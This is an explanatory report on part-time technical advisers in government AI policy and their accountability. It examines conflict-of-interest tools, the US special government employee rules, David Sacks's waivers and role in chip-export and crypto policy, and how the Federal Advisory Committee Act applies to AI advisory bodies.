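# Part-time technical advisers in government AI policy and their accountability

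## What part-time advisers do and why their accountability is difficult

A part-time adviser advises a government for a limited time while keeping another job, business or investments. In AI policy, most have been investors, company executives or academics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and 2026, and Matt Clifford, a company executive, advised the British prime minister on AI for part of 2025. Some advisers work several days a week and have a desk near the head of government, while others attend a few committee meetings a year. Part-time advisers work alongside career officials, civil servants hired on merit who stay when governments change.

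A part-time technical adviser gives a government knowledge that it struggles to hire. But the adviser may gain or lose money from what the government does next, and may be back in private business before anyone can tell whether the advice was good.

### Why governments look outside

Most of the people who know how to build a leading AI system work for companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not complete, but the gap is wide enough that many selection errors would not close it. Learning about these systems from outside the companies has also become harder. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic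 and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

A regulator who wants to write detailed rules needs technical knowledge. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, this knowledge is hard to get because it is scattered across the industry, some of it is latent, and it goes out of date as the industry changes. Firms are willing to supply it, but the article also notes that their expertise is entangled with their self-interest. Political scientists call it capture when policy regularly ends up serving the industry instead of the public. Legislators also rely on companies. Stanford HAI counted 5 AI witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025, and industry's share rose from 13% to 37% while academia's fell to 15%.

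Governments could in principle hire these people outright, but they pay far less than AI companies. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, pays more by adding an allowance to the normal scale. Its 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Ordinary government technology jobs also pay less than the market. Civil Service World's *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention* gives an estimated average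 gap of £27,000 for chief digital and data roles in Britain.

Government hiring is also slow. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment into the British civil service, says in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that AI specialists normally go from application to first day in about a week. The US government took 101 days to hire in fiscal year 2024. Under its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, OPM, the federal personnel office, aims to cut that to 80. Hiring at the EU AI Office took several months, and Transformer heard of candidates who took other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. EU citizenship rules also limit who can be hired.

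Appointing a part-time adviser avoids both problems. The government pays little or nothing, because the adviser still has an income from elsewhere, and it can often skip the usual hiring competition. But that income might also bias the advice.

Governments seem to rely on temporary and part-time experts partly by choice. The Civil Service Commission let the AI Security Institute hire specialists for fixed periods without open competition, on condition that it interviewed them several times and reported on its use of the exception. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. The EU AI Office, which has grown more slowly and has less money, has reached 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government posts in 2025, according to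 Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). It then set up the US Tech Force, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) describes its plans to bring in about 1,000 new technologists for two years each. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer.

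### Kinds of adviser

Advisers differ in how close they are to decisions and how much of their previous work they keep doing. The table shows the usual pattern for each kind of adviser, but individual appointments vary.

| | Pay from government | Tenure | Outside income | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual adviser to a leader | None, or for days worked | As long as the leader wants | Usually continues | Advises the leader in private; may also run a project |
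| Committee member | None, expenses or a fee | Fixed term, some meetings a year | Main job continues | Discusses and signs joint advice |
| Stakeholder representative | Usually none | As long as the organisation nominates them | Salary from the organisation they speak for | Puts that organisation's case |
| Chair of a public body | Part-time fee or none | Fixed term | Often continues, within limits | Guides strategy and senior staff |
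| Expert on an agency's staff | Salary, sometimes topped up | Fixed contract | Usually stops, but some keep stock or a job to return to | Technical work under a manager |
| Career official | Salary on a public scale | Permanent | Only with permission | Drafts, advises and carries out policy for any government |

One institution can use several kinds of adviser at once. The investor Ian Hogarth has chaired the AI Security Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has sat on its advisory board. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, also advises the prime minister. The European Commission lists a scientific panel of independent experts among the bodies that work with its AI Office.

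Committee members and stakeholder representatives can be hard to tell apart in a meeting, but they have different obligations. A member serving in a personal capacity is there to offer their own judgement, so an employer's interest in the outcome is a problem. A representative openly speaks for an interest, and whoever chooses the other participants has to make sure it is balanced.

Experts on an agency's staff come closest to career officials. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 enforcement jobs for 2027, with one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total and are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. People in these jobs have left their old ones and hardly count as part-time. Managers who join the US Tech Force, by contrast, come from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir on unpaid leave of one to two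 years. The Justice Department (2026) cleared them to keep their unvested restricted stock units, company shares that become theirs only on set dates, while in government. They may work for the government all week, but much of their future wealth still depends on a technology company.

Nobody knows how common such moves are. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies, found that only nine of its members collect data on how often people move between the public and private sectors.

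### What counts as a conflict of interest

The OECD (2003) guidelines, which are still in force, define a conflict of interest as a clash between an official's public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how the official does the job. An official can therefore have a conflict and still behave properly. If the interest has in fact compromised the work, the guidelines treat the case as misconduct, abuse of office or corruption.

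Suppose an adviser owns 2% of an AI start-up that investors value at $400 million, so her stake is worth $8 million on paper. A minister asks her whether the government should subsidise chip factories. The start-up rents many chips but makes none, and cheaper chips would cut its largest bill. If that raised the company's value by 10%, her stake would gain $800,000 in value.

Before the minister asks, the adviser has a potential conflict, one that would arise if her duties involved the interest. The conflict becomes actual once he asks and she starts work on an answer. A perceived conflict (the 2003 guidelines call it "apparent") does not exist, but an outsider would reasonably suspect it. For example, she might have sold the shares last year while the company's website still names her as an owner. The test in OECD training slides (2026) is what a reasonable observer could perceive.

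The 2003 guidelines cover family ties, affiliations and unpaid activity as well as financial interests, and they single out negotiations over a future job. A professor who owns no shares may still have a conflict if an AI company pays for her laboratory.

### Four tools

Governments have four main ways of dealing with the adviser's 2%.

The first is a declaration of interests, a written statement of jobs, holdings and ties. It needs enough detail for someone else to make a decision. She would have to give the company's name, the size of her stake and the company's dependence on rented chips, not just "shares in a technology company". She also has to update the declaration when things change. The OECD guidelines do not require publication, though they treat it as more appropriate the more senior the official. Under the guidelines, declaring an interest does not resolve the conflict, so somebody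 still has to read the form and act on it.

Proper recusal means that she neither joins the discussion nor receives the papers, and that the people affected know she has stepped aside. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that are unlikely to come up often. A single question about chip subsidies might qualify. But her stake also bears on export controls, copyright, safety rules and the government's own purchases of AI, and if she stayed out of all of those, she would have little left to advise on. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, made much the same objection to the Tech Force. He told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day, because he would not have assigned an ethics lawyer to "babysit" the adviser.

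Divestment, or selling the stake, removes the financial conflict, but it is the tool advisers have most reason to resist. Start-up shares have no public market, so an adviser may have to sell at a low price, and she gives up any future gains. A blind trust is a milder option, in which an independent manager holds and trades the assets without telling the owner. It works poorly for a single start-up stake, because the adviser knows what she put in and can assume it is still there until the manager sells it.

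The last tool, a waiver, is written permission to work on the matter despite the interest. The official who grants it might reason that a 2% stake is too small to sway the adviser, or that nobody else understands chips as well. The adviser keeps both the stake and the role. The OECD's examples of ways to resolve a conflict range from divestment to resignation from public office and do not include waivers. Whether a waiver is sound therefore depends on the official's judgement, which outsiders can assess only if they can read the reasons.

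Governments cannot always choose the strictest tool. The OECD warns that rules that are too strict may deter some people from public office, and in AI the people most likely to stay away are those with the most investments to sell.

### What accountability requires

All four tools deal with the adviser's interests, but they leave open who can make her explain herself afterwards. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the definition of accountability that best fits this problem. Bovens complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever can demand the explanation, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or sometimes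 a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition, and some would stop at explanation and debate. Bovens includes consequences because, without the possibility of them, the actor is merely supplying information. He does not require that anyone actually suffer a penalty, and he counts informal consequences such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later book chapter, keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences, and adds that the consequences may be good ones.

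On this definition, publishing the adviser's shareholdings makes her accountable only if a particular body examines them, questions her and can act on her answers.

Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to the one before. A career official in this chain answers to a manager and has years of future salary at stake. A part-time adviser is outside the chain and often answers only to the leader who picked her. That leader has reasons to be lenient, having chosen her and perhaps followed her advice. Dismissal also hurts her less when her main income comes from elsewhere.

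The nature of advice also makes accountability difficult. Bovens distinguishes accountability, which looks back at conduct, from consultation, which gathers views before a decision, though he accepts that it can be reasonable to make people answer for their part in a deliberation. When a chip subsidy goes wrong, the adviser can point out that the minister made the decision, while the minister can cite the experts' recommendation.

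Advisers are harder to hold accountable when they work in committees. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a joint decision, and members often leave before their ideas take effect or the failure becomes obvious. Those holding the committee to account can blame the organisation, the person at the top or every member equally. Bovens thinks it fairest to judge each person on their own contribution, but for an advisory committee this requires a record of who argued for what.

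Five questions about any part-time adviser follow from his definition.

1. Who appointed the adviser? The answer usually identifies the first forum, and the person who can end the appointment.
2. What interests did the adviser have? Without this, no forum can tell which conduct needs explaining.
3. Who checked? A forum has to be able to ask questions, and it matters whether the checker depended on the person who made the appointment.
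4. What was published? Parliaments, journalists and rival companies can act as forums only on what they are able to see.
5. What followed if something went wrong? This is Bovens's test of consequences, and it includes the case where nothing followed.

Suppose the minister himself appointed the adviser with the 2% stake. She declared the stake in full to his private office, which filed the form, and the government published nothing. She then recommended the subsidy. She has broken no rule, and the second question has a complete answer. But the only people who know enough to question her about the stake work for the minister who wanted her advice.

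## David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and crypto, 2025–2026

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner in Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in both industries. He had worked at the start-up that became PayPal, sold his own software company, Yammer, to Microsoft for $1.2 billion in 2012, and founded Craft in 2017. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco house during the 2024 campaign, and after the election Trump's team asked him to join the administration. He agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft.

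In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in May, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited press reports that the White House had scaled the job back because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or become a full-time government employee. Sacks wrote on X that he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. There was no open competition or Senate vote for the post.

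### The law on special government employees

Sacks could advise the White House part-time because he was a special government employee. Section 202 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, defines this as someone the government takes on for temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for at most 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. Congress created the category in 1962 to make it easier to recruit experts whose main job was elsewhere. Earlier laws had not distinguished properly between full-time and occasional officials, and qualified people repeatedly turned down seats on part-time committees, according to *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007). Robert Cusick wrote this memorandum to agency ethics officials as director of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch.

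Special government employee status mainly affects what an adviser may earn outside government. Section 209 makes it a crime for an official to take private pay for doing a government job. If a firm keeps paying a partner who now spends half of each week at the White House, a prosecutor might ask which job the money is for. Section 209 does not apply to special government employees or to people who work for the government without pay, and Sacks was both. His status still mattered because full-time presidential appointees may not earn any income from outside work.

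Sections 203 and 205 restrict officials who represent private clients before the government or share in the fees for doing so. The restrictions are looser for special government employees. According to *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, a law firm partner can usually share in the firm's fees from a case before his own agency if he has not worked on the case for the government. He can no longer do so once he has served more than 60 days in a year. At two and a half days a week, Sacks would have passed 60 days in early July 2025.

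Section 208, the main conflict-of-interest statute in the U.S. Code, covers special government employees as well as ordinary ones. An official commits a crime by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Advice or a recommendation is enough, even if the president makes the decision. The interests of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners count as his own, as do those of any organisation he serves as a partner, director or employee. For Sacks, the statute therefore covered Craft's investments as well as his personal ones. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the official acted wilfully.

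Two parts of the offence leave room for argument. Under federal ethics regulations, a "particular matter" can be a rule or even a bill if it focuses on an identifiable class of people or companies. Rules for issuers of one kind of digital coin would qualify, but a national plan touching most of the economy might be too broad for section 208 to apply. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the official's finances. The adviser in the earlier example owned 2% of a start-up that rents chips from other companies. A subsidy for chip factories would help her start-up only if it lowered the price of chips and those companies passed on the saving, so her lawyer could argue that the link is too indirect. If the effect were direct, it would not matter whether she stood to gain $800,000 or $8,000.

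An official who has such an interest can recuse, divest or ask for a waiver. A waiver under section 208(b)(1) takes three steps. The official describes the matter to whoever is responsible for appointing him, fully discloses the interest, and receives a written decision before starting work. The appointing official must find that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's services. The statute sets no limit in dollars or percentages. The regulations list factors to weigh, including the value of the interest, its size relative to the person's total assets and the sensitivity of the matter. (Members of federal advisory committees can get a different kind of waiver, for which the test is whether the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.)

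The government must normally consult the Office of Government Ethics before granting a conflict-of-interest waiver, but the office cannot block it. The White House therefore decides whether its own adviser's investments are too large for a waiver. The government must release a waiver to anyone who requests it, though it may withhold parts.

### Counting to 130

A limit of 130 days in 365 comes to 2.5 days a week. Since President Kennedy's time, the government has counted any part of a day as a whole day. An adviser who attends one hour-long meeting every weekday therefore reaches the limit after 26 weeks, having worked 130 hours. In 2005 the Defense Department asked to count every eight hours as one day for the 60-day threshold. Under that method, the same adviser would have used only about 16 days. The Office of Legal Counsel refused, partly because the ordinary meaning of "day" is a calendar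 day, and noted that the same counting rule had always applied to the 130-day limit.

The rule has exceptions for small tasks, which Cusick set out in the same month as that opinion. An adviser must count any day for which she claims government pay, even for part of the day. If the work is unpaid, she need not count a day on which she only filled in forms, scheduled meetings, read briefly at home or sent a brief message, such as an email of one or two sentences that takes five minutes to write. Cusick warned officials to apply the exceptions sensibly, so a day full of short messages would still count. Sacks was unpaid, so he could use all the exceptions.

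The agency makes a good-faith estimate of how many days the person will serve in the coming year. That estimate settles the person's status for the whole year, even if they work beyond the 130-day limit. The agency must make a new estimate for the next year, taking the previous year's experience into account.

In a letter dated 17 September 2025, Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). They calculated that his 130th day was 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration on 20 January, or 25 July if he had worked every business day. Both dates are right if 20 January counts as the first calendar day and federal holidays do not count as business days. The letter's date was the 167th business day of the administration. The table also includes the schedule Sacks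 had announced, which was half of each working week.

| Days worked from 20 January 2025 | 130th day | Days used by 17 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every calendar day | 29 May 2025 | 241 |
| Every business day | 25 July 2025 | 167 |
| 2.5 days a week | Mid-January 2026 | About 86 |

If Sacks kept to half-weeks, he was well within the 130-day limit when the members of Congress wrote to him. The White House and Craft had both told the San Francisco Standard in July that he was keeping to the limit. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it. The White House said he counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar, his informal title.

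That is a fair summary of the rule, but it does not settle what counted as work. If Sacks spent a Thursday at Craft's offices and took two calls about chip exports, that would probably be a government day under Cusick's guidance unless the calls were very short. The members of Congress asked whether he had held meetings or answered emails for the White House while in Silicon Valley. They also asked for a list of the days he had worked and the name of whoever was keeping count, and gave him until 1 October to reply. They noted that the number of days was not public, and neither Sacks nor the White House appears to have published a count since.

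Even if Sacks had exceeded the day limit, the rule on estimates would have protected his status for that first year, unless the original estimate was not made in good faith. The letter quotes OGE on the importance of accurate counting but does not mention this rule. A list of the days he worked would have mattered more for the second year, when the White House had to make a new estimate.

### What he sold and what he kept

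Sacks received two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever reported that the memo covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". On that wording, Sacks could work on rules for the whole industry but not, for example, on an enforcement case against one crypto company he had invested in.

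Before Sacks received the waiver, he and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. The assets included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. The remaining holdings were mainly shares in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell. Warren's letter of May 2025 gives the waiver's reasoning, which was that these shares made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets and so were "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity. He was still selling three other crypto holdings at the time.

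This percentage is difficult to judge without the total, which the White House did not give. 3.8% would be $19 million if Sacks had $500 million in investments and $76 million if he had $2 billion. The regulations allow officials to consider an interest relative to the person's wealth, which makes some sense because a gain of $100,000 means less to a billionaire than to a professor. But the regulations also include the value of the interest itself as a factor, and the relative measure alone lets the richest advisers keep the largest stakes. Warren asked OGE for the total and for Sacks's financial disclosure form, which was not public. Without the form, she wrote, outsiders could not check the waiver's factual claims.

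Sources differ on the date of the AI waiver, which is the longer of the two at 39 pages. The New York Times dates both waivers to March, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the AI waiver to June. The White House may have signed it in March and published it in June. The date matters because a section 208 waiver must be granted before the work it covers, and Sacks negotiated a large sale of AI chips in the Middle East in May.

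According to the AI waiver, Sacks was selling or had sold stakes in several AI-related companies, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House told the Times that he had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. But that figure depends on which companies the White House counted as potential conflicts. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said OGE had decided he should sell his investments in certain types of AI company and could keep others.

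The Times counted 708 technology investments in his filings that Sacks held directly or through Craft. It classed 449 of them, or 63%, as having ties to AI, and found 20 in crypto. The waiver labelled only 11 as AI interests and listed the other 438 as software or hardware makers. Some of those labels are hard to defend. Forty-one of the companies have "AI" in their names, and the waiver lists Palantir, a data analysis firm that advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision", as "software as a service". The White House defended the labels by saying that many of the software companies did not yet materially use AI in their core business, though it expected many of them to eventually.

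The Times's figure of 449 overstates Sacks's financial interest in AI policy because it counts companies that promote AI products on their websites. By 2025 that included a large share of all software companies, some of which may have added little more than a chatbot. The waiver's figure of 11 understates his interest because it leaves out companies that will soon depend on AI, and investors would already value those companies more highly if AI policy were favourable. Neither figure measures the money involved. The filings do not give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates on which he sold the others, so the Times could not work out whether he had made or lost money by joining the government. Hoffman said that the job had cost him money.

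Sacks left other corporate boards before joining the government but stayed on the board of Glue, an AI chat start-up he had helped to found. Hoffman said he stayed because "it was allowed". Glue announced $20 million in new funding in October 2025, some of it from Craft, though Hoffman said the deal dated from the year before. Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, used Sacks's government title when it advertised Craft's investment, describing Craft as co-founded by "White House A.I. adviser David Sacks". Vultron's chief executive told the Times that the funding came before Sacks took the post, and that the company had mentioned him because he was a big name in AI.

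### The policies he shaped

An executive order of 23 January 2025, which CounselStack reproduces, made the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the post Sacks held, one of the officials responsible for producing an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Trump presented the plan in July and signed orders to speed up the building of data centres and the export of AI systems. The plan promoted the production of autonomous drones for the military. Sacks had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, which make drones and other military products. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million army contract for AI night-vision goggles, but it had worked with the army before the plan existed, and the Times offered no evidence that Sacks was involved in the award.

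Sacks also influenced policy on chip exports. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips abroad, mainly to keep them from China. The Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Sacks worked to remove these restrictions and argued in White House meetings that America would win by selling its technology everywhere. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, held the same view. In May Sacks reached a deal to send 500,000 American chips, most of them Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates, although some White House officials feared that China would get access to them. In July he and Huang met Trump in the Oval Office and argued for selling chips to China itself, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

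Analysts estimated that Nvidia could gain as much as $200 billion in sales. It is less clear what Sacks could gain. The Times argued that spreading Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help his other investments, but that benefit depends on several steps, and section 208 requires a direct effect. Hoffman said that none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the Emirates deal and that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people. Sacks may simply have believed that selling American technology widely is good for America, as an investor with decades in Silicon Valley is likely to, whatever he owns. Disclosure forms and waivers would not pick up this kind of bias.

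Sacks's policy work was more closely linked to his finances in crypto than in AI. He chaired the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets and promoted the GENIUS Act, which passed in July 2025 and regulates stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price of one dollar). Craft, his venture capital firm, owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers. The stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo said on its website that its service fitted the new rules perfectly, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public.

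Hoffman replied that the Act "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but a law can raise the value of every company in a small industry without naming any of them. For that reason, the regulations extend section 208 to bills that focus on an identifiable class, and Sacks needed a waiver that covered rules of general application. Hoffman's answer shows that he stayed within the waiver, but not whether the White House should have granted it.

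### Who checked

Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, reviewed the waivers and told Michigan Public (2025) that they were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis. She told Loizos that the crypto waiver was "graft", the work of a White House lawyer doing Trump's bidding. In an interview with Allyn (2025), she compared the AI waiver to a presidential pardon. A valid waiver removes the offence under section 208, so a later administration could not prosecute Sacks for work that the waiver covered, however much he earned from it. Unlike a typical pardon, the waiver protected him in advance. A prosecutor could in principle still argue that he had not fully disclosed his interests, as the statute requires for a waiver.

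Sacks and the White House rejected all of this. He said that he had sold assets at a cost to himself and that OGE had approved his waivers. Hoffman called the conflict-of-interest story false. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that Sacks had stayed out of any matter that could affect his finances until he sold the interest or received a waiver. The law requires this, but it is hard to confirm that he did so. Sacks started work around 20 January and received the crypto waiver on 5 March, so for about six weeks he should have recused himself from much of crypto policy. Huston did not give the Times a list of the matters he had stayed out of.

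OGE played a smaller part than Sacks's answer suggests. According to the crypto waiver, the White House consulted the office, but the decision was "ultimately" within the White House's own discretion. OGE was also weak at the time, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver. Senator Warren asked the acting director whether the White House had consulted OGE before or after the firing, what OGE had recommended, and whether the White House had followed the recommendation. The answers would help show whether anyone independent had examined the waiver closely. According to her office, her bill, the SEER Act, would have required OGE to agree to waivers for special government employees and made those waivers public. It did not become law while Sacks was in the post.

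Warren wrote to Sacks about his crypto holdings on 6 March, and two months later he had not replied. She and her colleagues were in the minority in both chambers, so they could send letters but could not issue subpoenas on their own. In Bovens's terms, they were a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement but could not compel Sacks to answer.

The clearest check on Sacks came from inside the White House and concerned appearances. He wanted *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors, to host the July summit where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. *All-In* asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not want the administration to seem to endorse the podcast, according to two people who spoke to the Times, and she had a co-host added. Hoffman said that the reception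 never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event. Wiles could act because Sacks needed her cooperation, but not Warren's or OGE's. But she was also part of the White House that had granted his waivers, and she had no reason to publicise the disagreement, which became public only because two people talked to reporters.

### His departure

Sacks announced on Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving because his time as a special government employee had ended. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee. Bose, reporting for Reuters, noted that Sacks had presided over a loosening of limits on chip exports to China and intended to keep promoting the AI policy framework that the White House had released the week before. In *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Mitchell (2026) reported that an administration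 official had confirmed the departure and that Sacks had not served his 130 days as a special government employee consecutively.

If Sacks's first year began on 20 January 2025, only 66 calendar days of his second had passed when he left on 26 March 2026, so he cannot have used 130 days in that second year. He could have reached 130 in the 365 days before he left, since the statute refers to "any period" of that length, and that would fit a schedule of about two and a half days a week. Or the White House may have looked at his first year and decided that it could not honestly predict fewer than 130 days in the second. No published record shows which of these happened. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, accused him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

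## Company leaders on US advisory committees

When David Sacks left his White House job in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), he became subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act covers groups, not individuals, so a president can take private advice from one investor without publishing any of it. If he puts that investor on a panel and asks for its joint advice, the panel normally has to meet in public and keep records.

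Company leaders have advised the US government on AI by sitting on advisory committees without leaving their companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. In 2026 President Trump filled most of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with technology executives and investors.

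### What the Act requires

The Act applies when the president or an agency sets up a group to give advice and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. A task force made up only of cabinet officials is therefore exempt. The Act has five main requirements for the groups it covers.

- **Charter.** Before the committee can meet, the government must file a document giving its purpose, its expected cost, how often it will meet and which agency is responsible for it. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it.
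- **Balance.** The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The government must also make sure that neither the person who appoints the members nor any special interest has undue influence on the advice.
- **Open meetings.** The government must announce meetings in the Federal Register, its official gazette, and let the public attend and submit statements. An agency can close a meeting only for listed reasons, such as classified information or trade secrets, and must give those reasons in writing.
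- **Records.** The public can inspect minutes, drafts and working papers, apart from material that the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold.
- **A federal officer.** A government employee must approve each meeting in advance, attend it and, if necessary, adjourn it.

In a routine notice from the Biden years, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), the Department of Energy, which handled the council's paperwork, announced a five-hour online meeting, promised a livestream and named the federal officer responsible. Within a year of receiving a public report from a committee that advises him, the president must also tell Congress what he will do about its recommendations or why he will do nothing.

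The Act sets no fines, so enforcement depends on someone going to court. In 1994 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the government from using a report on a rare fish because the scientific panel behind it had broken the Act. In 2020 a judge halted a Justice Department commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. But courts have found it hard to judge whether a committee's membership is balanced. When consumer groups challenged a food safety committee in 1989, the three appeal judges each wrote a separate opinion and disagreed on whether a court could rule on the question at all.

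The openness rules also have a large gap because they generally do not apply to subcommittees that report to the main committee. A subcommittee can work on a draft in private for months, and the full committee can then approve it after an hour of public discussion, provided that the discussion is genuine.

### Experts and representatives

The Act has few rules on members' own finances. The ethics rules that apply to a member depend on whether the government appoints her as an expert or as a representative.

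Suppose an adviser who owns 2% of an AI start-up, a stake worth $8 million, joins a committee on chip supply. If the government wants her own judgement, it should appoint her as a special government employee. She then files a financial disclosure form, and section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, covers her. If the government wants her to argue for start-ups that rent chips, she is a representative. Representatives are not government employees, so section 208 does not apply to her and nobody has to review her stake. The reasoning is that everyone on the committee knows whose interests she represents.

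Agencies can easily avoid conflict-of-interest checks by appointing committee members as representatives of outside groups. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies had done this with members they chose for their expertise. These members gave what looked like independent advice, but no one had reviewed their interests.

Special government employees face looser conflict-of-interest rules on advisory committees than in other government work. A committee member may work on a matter that affects her whole industry, including her employer, as long as it does not affect her employer differently from the other companies. This exemption covers her job and salary but not her shares. A separate exemption covers shares in listed companies, up to $25,000 in any one company for industry-wide matters. A salaried engineer can often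 serve under these two exemptions, but a founder whose wealth is nearly all in company stock is far above the limit and needs a waiver for any matter that section 208 covers.

Many committee reports are too broad to count as "particular matters", so section 208 does not apply to them. A recommendation about export licences for advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make, would probably count. A committee can therefore avoid most conflict-of-interest problems by keeping its advice general, though such advice can still be worth a lot of money to an industry.

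### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national security. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Several members worked at universities or research institutes, or had held senior government posts. Four were serving executives of large cloud computing companies: Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Two others were investors. Schmidt remained a paid technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, until early 2020, and owned billions of dollars of its shares.

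These companies sold computing to the government and were competing to sell more. While Catz, Horvitz and Jassy sat together on the commission, Oracle and Amazon each went to court over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Microsoft won in 2019. Catz had earlier been accused of arguing against Amazon at a private dinner with Trump, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). The rivalry probably stopped the commission from favouring any one of them, but it gave them no reason to oppose advice that would help them all, such as more federal spending on AI.

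At first, the commission did not announce its meetings or publish its papers, and in September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, sued over both. The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019, reasoning that Congress had called the commission an independent establishment of the federal government and that the Act covers establishments in the executive branch.

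The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee and so did not have to hold open meetings. McFadden rejected this argument too in June 2020, holding that Congress had placed the commission under both laws.

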